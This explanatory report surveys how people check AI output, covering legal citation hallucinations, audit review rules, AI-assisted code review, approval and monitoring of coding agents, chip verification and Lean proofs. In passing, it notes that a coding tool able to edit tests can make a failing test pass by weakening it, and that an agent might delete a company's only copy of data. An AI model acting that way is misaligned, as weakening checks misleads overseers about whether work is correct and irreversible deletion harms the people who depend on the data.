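The decision rule describes a careful reviewer, but people's own reasons for checking match it surprisingly well. In the public survey by Kelley and colleagues, some respondents checked because the topic was important, their employer required it, or a mistake would embarrass them. Others didn't check because the task was unimportant, they trusted the output, or checking took too long. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." These reasons correspond to the rule's three factors, which are the loss from an error, the probability of error, and the time and effort of checking.

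Answers varied widely. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 13% said they always checked and 18% said they didn't. The question was open-ended, so these percentages depend partly on how people phrased their replies.

The weak point is users' estimate of how likely an error is. Some respondents checked at first and stopped once they trusted the results. Those early checks are evidence, but someone who stops checking gets no more of it and won't notice if the output is worse with the next model or topic.

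Checking only what looks suspicious, as 11% described, has a similar problem. If a quarter of the errors in the 40-claim memo look suspicious and the manager catches 80% of those, the chance that at least one error remains falls only from 87% to about 80%.

A survey of professionals gives more detail about trust. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers to describe 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. As Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, explain, the survey separated three kinds of confidence:

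| Confidence in | Associated with |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | Less critical thinking |
| One's own ability to do the task without AI | More critical thinking |
| One's own ability to evaluate the output | More critical thinking |

General trust in generative AI made no significant difference. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues also found that critical thinking shifted from producing material to verifying information, combining AI responses with other work and overseeing the task.

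This pattern also fits the rule, because people who think the AI is usually right see less to gain from a check, and those who trust their own judgement expect their checks to work. That is reasonable if their confidence is accurate. But the survey can't show whether confidence affects checking or the reverse, since workers who examine output closely may lose confidence in the AI because of the errors they find.

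Akgun and Toker's own survey of 891 university students in the United States and Türkiye found a less direct connection. Critical thinking was linked to whether students divided up the work with the AI and actively reworked its output. Neither their confidence in working with the AI nor their opinion of their own thinking ability predicted it directly. The study measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question, so it too relies on self-reports.

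### What people do when someone is watching

Observations of what users actually do are harder to find than surveys, and they seem to show less checking. About seven in ten of the consultants using GPT-4 apparently never questioned its answers in the chat. Chat logs probably understate checking because they omit checks made elsewhere, while surveys probably overstate it.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) provides another small piece of evidence. One version of the study's chatbot offered users short quizzes intended to make them consider opposing answers. Even with these prompts in front of them, participants skipped most of the quizzes, answering about 0.8 of the 2.5 or so they saw per task, according to the logs.

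By contrast, the blind spreadsheet users all checked the AI's output, perhaps partly because researchers were watching. None of these studies compared what the same people said they checked with what they actually checked during ordinary work, which would be the most useful comparison.

People's ratings of their own skills can also rise without a matching change in ability. Zahra and colleagues followed 14 students through a statistics course in which they used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner". By the end, the students rated themselves higher on eight of nine aspects of AI literacy, but their scores on a standard critical thinking test hadn't changed. This is only weak evidence, because the study had so few students and no comparison group.

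### Whether people can judge their own understanding

Reviewers also have to decide when to stop checking, and many will probably stop when they feel they understand the output. Eleftheriou and colleagues tested how well people's feeling of understanding matches their actual understanding. They randomly assigned 85 people aged 19 to 27, most of them students, to a standard chatbot or to one of three versions designed to make users think harder.

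Participants used the chatbot to learn a university concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding out of five and answered an open question, which a researcher marked. Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 on average but scored only 1.90 out of 3. They scored 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. Both scores were the lowest of the four groups.

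Another version gave hints and let users request the full solution. Its users scored statistically significantly higher on the puzzle than those with the standard chatbot. Scores on the concept didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the standard chatbot's users may have come last there by chance. The self-ratings and the marks also used different scales, so it's hard to say exactly how overconfident anyone was.

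The participants were learning from the chatbot, and nobody asked them to find its mistakes. An experienced buyer reading about clothing brands may judge their own understanding much better than a student learning a new concept. But a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand more than they do, and a reviewer who relies on that feeling may stop checking too early.

Before signing the memo, the manager can use a similar test by closing the document and writing down why the company should invest in one brand instead of another and which figures would change that decision. If the manager can't do this, they don't yet know enough to choose which 12 claims to check.

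## How lawyers, accountants and consultants verify documents they sign

If the clothing company invests in the wrong brand, the manager will have to explain the memo to an employer. A lawyer who signs a brief also answers to the court, and an auditor answers to a regulator, and neither can blame the software for errors. Forvis Mazars, a large accounting firm, expects its professionals to be able to defend AI-assisted content as if they had drafted it themselves, according to Accounting Today's *False info, real problems*. Consultants usually need no licence, but their firm's name is on the report and the client can demand a refund.

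Readers can also trace many claims in these documents to a record, such as a published judgment for a statement of law, an invoice or bank statement for an audited figure, or a book or article for a consultant's footnote. This makes checking each claim more practical than it is for a forecast, and an opponent or a curious academic can check the claims if the signer doesn't.

### Checking a legal citation

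A US case citation gives the names of the parties, then the volume, series and page where the judgment appears. A lawyer checks four things:

1. The case exists, and its name matches its reference.
2. Any quotation is exact.
3. The case supports the proposition.
4. The case is still good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has displaced the point.

A lawyer has to look for the case in a legal database or court records, not in the chat. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the New York lawyers fined $5,000 in 2023 responded to doubts about their cases by submitting copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

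A reference can also be real but belong to a different case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a judgment at that reference, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A lawyer checks a quotation by searching the judgment for the exact words and confirming the page number. Checking that the judgment supports the point it is cited for takes longer, because the lawyer has to find what the court itself decided (the holding) among the losing side's arguments and the reasoning of lower courts.

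For the last check, lawyers use a citator, a tool that lists later decisions and marks cases that courts have overruled. A case can pass this check even though the rule it describes is no longer law, so the lawyer has to check the status of the rule too. For example, LexisNexis's research assistant, Lexis+ AI, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case is real and describes the standard, and the citator showed a positive symbol beside it. But the standard came from an older case, *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

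*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation to a real source is enough only if the source supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of proceedings.

Lawyers who only confirm that each case exists will miss many errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Misrepresentations and false quotations could pass an existence check. Their true share may be higher, since courts and opponents can spot an invented case more easily than a subtle misreading.

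### What a study of legal research tools found

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search their databases and give the results to a language model before it writes an answer. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce invented cases, and some publishers advertised that it eliminated them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so they couldn't pick questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general legal research questions, 70 depended on a place or time, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. They put the questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and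 graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Roughly 45% of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% of Lexis+ AI's. The two tools look equally safe when incomplete answers are counted, because Ask Practical Law AI so rarely gave a complete one.

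Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false, or if it was true but "misgrounded", which means that the cited source didn't support it. Their example of a misgrounded answer is the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The statement was correct when they wrote it, but a lawyer who relied on that citation in court would have no authority for the statement.

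A false answer can also include a real citation. One answer from Westlaw's tool was that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. In four of the ten Westlaw examples that the researchers published, the tool's answer was the opposite of what the court had held.

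Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool, which often found useful sources but misread them. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was failing to find the best sources (47%). Lawyers may be able to catch a misreading just by reading the cited case, but to catch a poor search they have to look for better cases themselves.

Magesh and colleagues also saw Westlaw's tool repeat rules from overruled cases without citing any case. Someone who checks only the citations will miss those statements. It is safer to check what supports each statement of law in the draft.

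The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and the tools were already changing during the study, so these percentages don't measure the error rate of everyday legal research. But a public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said Westlaw and Lexis tools had the same fault in ordinary use, citing cases that did not contain the principle claimed.

### Later tests

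The closest successor is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which compared three legal research products, ChatGPT and practising lawyers on 200 US questions. Law firms supplied the questions, and evaluators graded the July 2025 answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. On an overall score that included the quality of sources, the four AI products received 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks partly because they wrote shorter answers.

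The test provides little evidence about the products that Magesh and colleagues criticised. It covered Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors took part voluntarily and could withdraw before publication. There seems to be no comparable later study of the Lexis and Westlaw tools, though court records show that errors still get through. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. According to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), the court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

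Liu and colleagues tested general chatbots by giving 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checking more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates include only cases that didn't exist or had the wrong name, so misrepresented holdings would add to them.

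### Sullivan & Cromwell's motion

In April 2026, lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). It even misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

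Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. On 18 April, Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised in a letter to Chief Judge Martin Glenn. A three-page list of the errors accompanied it, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

Looking up each reference would have exposed the invented cases described in these reports, and comparing quotations from the Bankruptcy Code with its text would have exposed the misquotations. These are the two quickest checks, and neither takes much legal judgement.

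Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm already had comprehensive policies and training on AI. But Dietderich told the judge the firm hadn't followed its protocols or properly reviewed the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm filed a corrected motion, rechecked its other filings in the case and found no other errors that it attributed to AI. It also told the judge it was considering further changes to training and review.

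Lawyers who delete an invented case from a brief also need to find a real authority for each statement of law it supported, or delete the statement too. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers removed fake citations but left the statements those citations had supported. The court called this a coverup.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The errors in Deloitte's report for the Australian government were in material that looks like paperwork. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024 to review the system that enforces jobseekers' obligations, and published the report in July 2025.

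Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleagues with works they had never written, and alerted the media. A journalist's enquiry of 22 August, which DEWR later released, listed several of these works. The report cited two books under the name of the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, and Crawford confirmed that neither existed. An article under Carolyn Adams's name also appeared to be invented.

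The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to justify a recommendation about the system's design. According to the enquiry, Carney's article actually argued against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

Searching a library catalogue or publisher's website would have exposed the invented books, and opening the judgment would have exposed the quotation. Carney's article needed a closer check, because someone tidying the references might have found the right title, corrected it and moved on without reading the argument.

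Deloitte told the Department of Finance in September that staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes". DEWR had approved AI tools only for analysing computer code. DEWR complained that Deloitte hadn't disclosed that AI had caused the errors, and demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

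Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a new review, and the firm delivered a corrected report on 26 September. In October its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, formally apologised to DEWR by letter and accepted responsibility on the firm's behalf for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025).

Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings. That may be true of the technical work on the code, which didn't depend on law journals. The claim is less reassuring for the legal discussion, because if a firm can replace a source without changing the sentence it supports, the sentence probably wasn't based on that source.

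### What the case count can and cannot measure

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the database of court decisions mentioned above. According to Vaquill, it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from the same month, gives a total of 2,203 cases for a public tracker that is probably the same database. In Britain, a separate list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

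None of these totals is an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. Vaquill counted 361 US entries involving lawyers in 2026 so far. That would be about one entry per 280 documents if lawyers had filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in that time, or about one per 28,000 if they had filed ten million.

The number of errors is also uncertain. Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. This leaves out errors that no opponent or judge noticed. But some entries record only a warning, and 885 of the US entries involve people representing themselves, who may have no access to a commercial database. Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 US entries involving lawyers, so a count of lawyers punished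 for using AI would be much smaller.

The cumulative total can also keep growing while the problem eases. It rose from 1,455 in mid-May to 2,184 in October, yet *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, but courts may also have stopped writing about every incident, in which case the fall would be weak evidence that the problem is easing.

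Court orders can also contain errors from generative AI. A federal court in Mississippi issued a restraining order that cited a non-existent decision and declarations from fictitious people, after a law clerk used generative AI. In October 2026 an appeals court moved the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Lawyers therefore can't assume that a court will catch errors the parties missed.

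### What the legal rules require

American, English and Australian rules all leave responsibility with the lawyer, but they differ in how precisely they describe the check:

| Rule | What the lawyer must do | Limits on the method |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 (2024) | Verify output to a degree that suits the tool and the task | Leaves the method to the lawyer |
| *Ayinde* judgment, English High Court (2025) | Check the accuracy of AI research before using it professionally | Requires authoritative sources |
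| Practice Note SC Gen 23, Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) | Verify that citations in submissions exist, are accurate and are relevant, and state this in the document | Forbids verification solely by generative AI |

The American opinion is advice on existing professional rules and is not itself binding. Its flexibility suits varied work. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in the full set. Relying on a sample is harder to justify for a brief, where one invented case can lead to a sanction.

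The *Ayinde* judgment is stricter about which sources a lawyer consults. The High Court considered *Ayinde* together with a case in which a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. The court held that the duty to check also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, and warned of penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

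Liu and colleagues provide good support for the New South Wales ban on checking only with AI. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best system, GPT-5 with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of wrong page references. It scored 55.0% overall on a measure that also penalises false alarms, which, combined with the 84.4%, implies that only about two in five of its warnings were right. A lawyer could use such a system to decide where to look first, but deleting everything it flagged would remove many good citations.

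American courts are moving towards more specific duties. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a Texas proposal under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. That wording nearly covers the first three checks on a lawyer's list. It would not cover the fourth, whether a later court has overruled the holding, so that check still falls under the general duty of competence.

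### How accountants review AI-assisted work

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, requires auditors to keep files that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand. The files must show the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached, as well as who did the work, who reviewed it and when. This standard is older than generative AI but applies whether or not an auditor used it, so an AI summary without the underlying documents wouldn't meet the standard.

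Forvis Mazars has added its own requirements for AI. Accounting Today reports that reviewers have to do the following:

- compare the output with the source documents, and confirm that summaries are faithful and that references are correct and current;
- look for missing facts or exceptions, and compare the output with the rest of the client's file and known risks;
- check formulas and changes to the data, and assess whether the assumptions and conclusions are sound.

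The list, which includes fact-checking, exposing errors and challenging conclusions, is more detailed than any of the legal rules above. The firm also discusses planned AI use before an engagement begins. On higher-risk audits, a partner or managing director from outside the team reviews the team's main judgements and checks whether it followed the AI policy.

A reviewer who didn't help produce a report has less reason to defend it. Wenzel Reyes of MindBridge, an audit software company, told Accounting Today that someone who worked on a report will naturally say they are comfortable with it. He also said that a partner can ask a junior for the documents behind a conclusion, but can't trace a model's reasoning that way. The reviewer has to use the records to work out what supports the conclusion.

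Another firm, Armanino, makes staff tick a box at each stage to confirm that they have reviewed the work and agree with it. This records who was responsible, but a hurried reviewer can tick the box without reading anything. A record of which invoice or table the reviewer opened would be better evidence that they checked the work.

All of this comes from the firms themselves, which don't report how often reviewers follow the rules or how many errors they find. Sullivan & Cromwell and Deloitte both had review procedures that their staff didn't follow. Denny Ard of Forvis Mazars said the firm has zero tolerance for skipping review but accepts that reviewers will sometimes miss things. To enforce that distinction, a firm must be able to tell a skipped review from a poor one, which is another reason to record what the reviewer read.

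### Does full checking cancel the time saved?

Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers who check every proposition and citation from an AI research tool by hand lose much of the promised efficiency, while those who don't may neglect their duties of competence and supervision. Longer answers worsen the problem by giving lawyers more to check. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

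One reply is that lawyers have always had to read cases. A lawyer who would have found and read twenty cases anyway can let the tool suggest them and spend the same time reading. Magesh and colleagues accept that the tools may be valuable for starting research, despite the hidden errors.

Whether an AI draft saves a lawyer time depends partly on which cases it cites. Suppose it takes 3 minutes to check that a case exists and matches its quotation, and another 15 to read it for support and later history. A specialist writing from experience might cite twenty familiar cases and need only the quick check, which takes an hour. If the AI draft cites twenty unfamiliar cases, the full check takes six hours, so the draft is worthwhile only if it saves more than five hours of research and writing. For a lawyer new to the subject, who would have had to read twenty cases either way, the AI draft compares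 much more favorably.

Newer models may be making citations harder for specialists to check. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document. The cases cited by GPT-3.5 models were mostly landmarks, which had themselves been cited a median of over 500 times, but for GPT-4o the median was as low as 105. Less famous cases may fit an argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to know them already.

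Software can look up a reference or compare a quotation with a judgment faster than a person can, provided it has access to the text. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes tools that point out omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony, so that the lawyer can start with the weakest passages. The lawyer still has to read a case to decide whether it supports a proposition, which is the slowest part of the check.

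Nobody seems to have compared how long lawyers take to write the same brief with fully checked AI help and without AI. One law firm's assessment, quoted by Magesh and colleagues, found that the need to verify answers made any efficiency gains "difficult to measure". A firm could measure them by recording the hours its lawyers spend researching, drafting and checking similar briefs with and without AI, including time spent replacing citations that failed the check.

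## How software engineers, chip designers and mathematicians verify AI work

Engineers and mathematicians can leave more of the checking to machines than lawyers, who have to read a judgment to find out whether it supports a proposition. A computer can run code, simulate a circuit before anyone manufactures it, and check every step of a proof written in a formal language. These checks take little effort to repeat, and their results don't depend on how persuasive the AI output is. But each check tests only what someone specified, so a person still has to make sure it was the right thing to test.

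### Four steps for checking code

Suppose an engineer at the clothing company asks an AI coding tool for a program that calculates each brand's sales growth. The tool's work arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the company's shared code. A careful check has four steps:

1. Read the change.
2. Run the existing tests.
3. Write a test for the doubtful case.
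4. Ask a colleague to review the change.

An engineer can read the code to check whether the program divides by last year's sales, as it should, and whether the tool changed files unrelated to the task. Longer changes are harder to check this way, and some faults are very hard to spot by reading alone. An invented software package, for example, looks like a real one until someone searches for it.

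Tests are short programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The existing tests show whether the change broke something that used to work, but they show little about new features. The AI tool can write tests for those, but if it misread "growth" as growth in the number of garments sold, its tests will check for the same wrong percentage that its code calculates, and they will pass.

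The doubtful case here is a brand launched this year. It had no sales last year, so the growth formula divides by zero. The program might crash, or it might show 0% and put a successful new brand near the bottom of the ranking. Before writing the test, the engineer has to decide what the right result is, perhaps the word "new" instead of a percentage. This step can't catch a problem that nobody thinks of.

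A colleague may object that the finance department subtracts returned goods from sales, or that the company already has a program that does the same job. Such objections challenge the purpose of the change as well as its details, but they depend on the colleague having time to read the change.

### When the test is wrong

Correct code can fail a test because the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real repair to open-source software, and a model's repair counts as correct if it passes the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

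A test for the growth program would have this fault if it required a column called "growth_rate" when the request never specified a name. A program that called the column "growth" would fail even if all its figures were correct.

The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the full set. The 59.4% rate probably doesn't apply to the rest, because tests that reject correct solutions would be concentrated among the problems that models often failed. The audit also couldn't reveal much about tests that are too lenient, because a wrong solution that passes counts as a success. Professional developers had already screened these problems once, which is why the name includes "Verified".

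When a test fails, an engineer should find out whether the code or the test is wrong before changing either. It also makes sense to read any changes to the tests, because a coding tool that can edit both can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced the results through the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

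The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They did this because early adopters were already more productive than their colleagues, and simply comparing the two groups would have counted that difference as an effect of AI. The subtraction would also remove the effect of a change everyone made, such as splitting work into smaller pull requests.

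Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, with an initial jump of about 12% and the rest building up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

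Reviewers couldn't keep up. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company filled much of the gap with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
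| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests more than tripled, so the number without human review rose roughly ninefold. Typical reviewers still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company's records don't show whether reviewers read the code carefully, or at all, before approving it without comment.

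### What the merge and revert rates show

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the code was as good as before. Lenient reviewers would keep the merge rate high whatever the quality. A revert requires someone to notice a fault, and fewer people were reading the code. Although the share of pull requests reverted fell, the number of reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times its earlier level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times.

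He and colleagues note that their measures don't cover defects, outages or hard-to-maintain code. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. Companies with older code or tighter budgets might gain less.

Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments. At least some reviewers apparently gave AI-written code extra attention, though the labeled work may also have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

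### Whether other reviewers face the same problem

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers who do a lot of code review, warns that the volume can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers said AI reviewers improved quality and speed, but those who used them didn't report less difficulty keeping up. The paper also mentions a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code.

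Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of a project got AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. It would be safer to review these contributors' work more closely than core members' work, because they are less likely to know what a change might break.

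But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference across more than 2,000 repositories connected with AI development. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific AI users account for most of it.

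### How review time affects productivity

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a randomised trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

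In February 2026, METR reported that developers who returned from its first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the new data unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the study. AI may well help most with those tasks, in which case the estimate understates the time saved.

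Studies may disagree partly because of the age of the code. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. METR's developers were working on mature projects, where a reviewer has to consider many unwritten conventions.

### From approving each step to watching

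Many coding tools are now agents, which edit files, run programs and react to the results over many steps. A user can approve each action beforehand, or let the agent proceed and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's 2026 study of its own coding agent, Claude Code, describes how this choice changes as users gain experience.

New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

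That is plausible, but part of the increase may come from the permission settings themselves. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption, while someone who has given blanket permission has to interrupt. People who complete 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten. The study didn't measure whether interruptions came in time to prevent errors.

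Monitoring suits reversible actions better than irreversible ones. If an agent writes a poor growth formula, the engineer can notice it later and restore the old version. If it deletes the company's only copy of last year's sales, interrupting it a minute later will not recover the data. An engineer can reasonably let an agent take reversible actions without asking, but require approval for irreversible ones.

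### How chip designers check AI output

A company can't correct a chip after manufacture as easily as it can update a website, so hardware engineers describe the circuit in a language similar to code and test that description extensively before production. This work makes up more than half of the total development effort, according to *Controlling Context* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

Engineers can't simulate every case. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second. Engineers have to choose which cases to simulate, and for some parts of a chip they can use a mathematical proof that covers every case.

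Researchers at Intel interviewed ten hardware and seven software engineers at a large chip company, all heavy users of its internal AI tools. None of the engineers considered inaccuracy a reason not to use AI, though the researchers had expected accuracy to be a main concern. The engineers relied on the code reviews, tests and validation that their work already had to pass, whether a person or a model had produced it.

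The engineers' most common technique was to divide the work into small pieces. One hardware engineer said the AI handled 10 to 20 lines of code very well but could go "off the rails" when asked to make one change in 100. Small pieces are also easier to check. Another engineer pasted in short functions so they could test each one separately, which reduced the risk of missing an error.

Eleven engineers described tools that misread tables or document structure, for example by answering from a neighbouring cell. A number from the wrong cell can look plausible, so the engineer has to check it against the document. Nine complained that answers were too generic to use, six reported trouble with numerical tasks such as converting between number formats, and only five mentioned hallucination.

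Eight of the 17 doubted that novices would be good at spotting inaccurate output. They used their own experience to judge whether an answer made sense, and novices have less of it. This is a concern for companies that expect junior engineers to supervise AI tools.

The study explains why these engineers felt safe, but it relied on interviews and didn't count the errors that got past the company's checks, so it can't show whether they were safe. The participants were enthusiastic users, so the study would have missed engineers who had abandoned the tools as inaccurate. The participants' confidence rests on the assumption that someone still does the reviews properly, and the software company's experience shows how quickly reviews can get worse when output grows.

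Software engineering researchers seem more wary of using AI where its output is hard to check. The 457 respondents in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* used it mostly for writing and the early stages of research, and did most of the work on methods and analysis themselves. They worried about inaccuracy and bias. In an earlier survey that the paper describes, staff at one research institute accepted AI for narrow tasks with checkable results but disagreed about using it for peer review.

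### What a Lean proof guarantees

Mathematicians can go further than testing by writing definitions, a statement and its proof in a programming language called Lean. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows logically. If the proof passes, the statement follows from the definitions and Lean's basic assumptions, and holds in every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many. This is about as strong as verification gets, though there is a remote possibility of a bug in the checker.

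The guarantee applies only to the formal statement, which may not match what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero. This convention is harmless to experts who know about it, but it means someone could prove in Lean that the clothing company's new brand, with no sales last year and $5 million this year, grew by 0%. The proof would be valid, but a manager who relied on it would wrongly conclude that sales hadn't grown.

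Contradictory assumptions cause another problem. Lean would accept a proof that every prime number divisible by four is greater than a million, which is true only because no prime is divisible by four. A similar contradiction could be hard to see in a long formal statement, and the theorem would then not apply to any actual case.

When AI writes a proof in Lean, a person has to compare the formal statement, its assumptions and the definitions it uses with the original problem. They also need to check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions and leaves no steps unfinished, both of which Lean can list automatically. Most of the saving in human effort comes from the statement often being much shorter than the proof.

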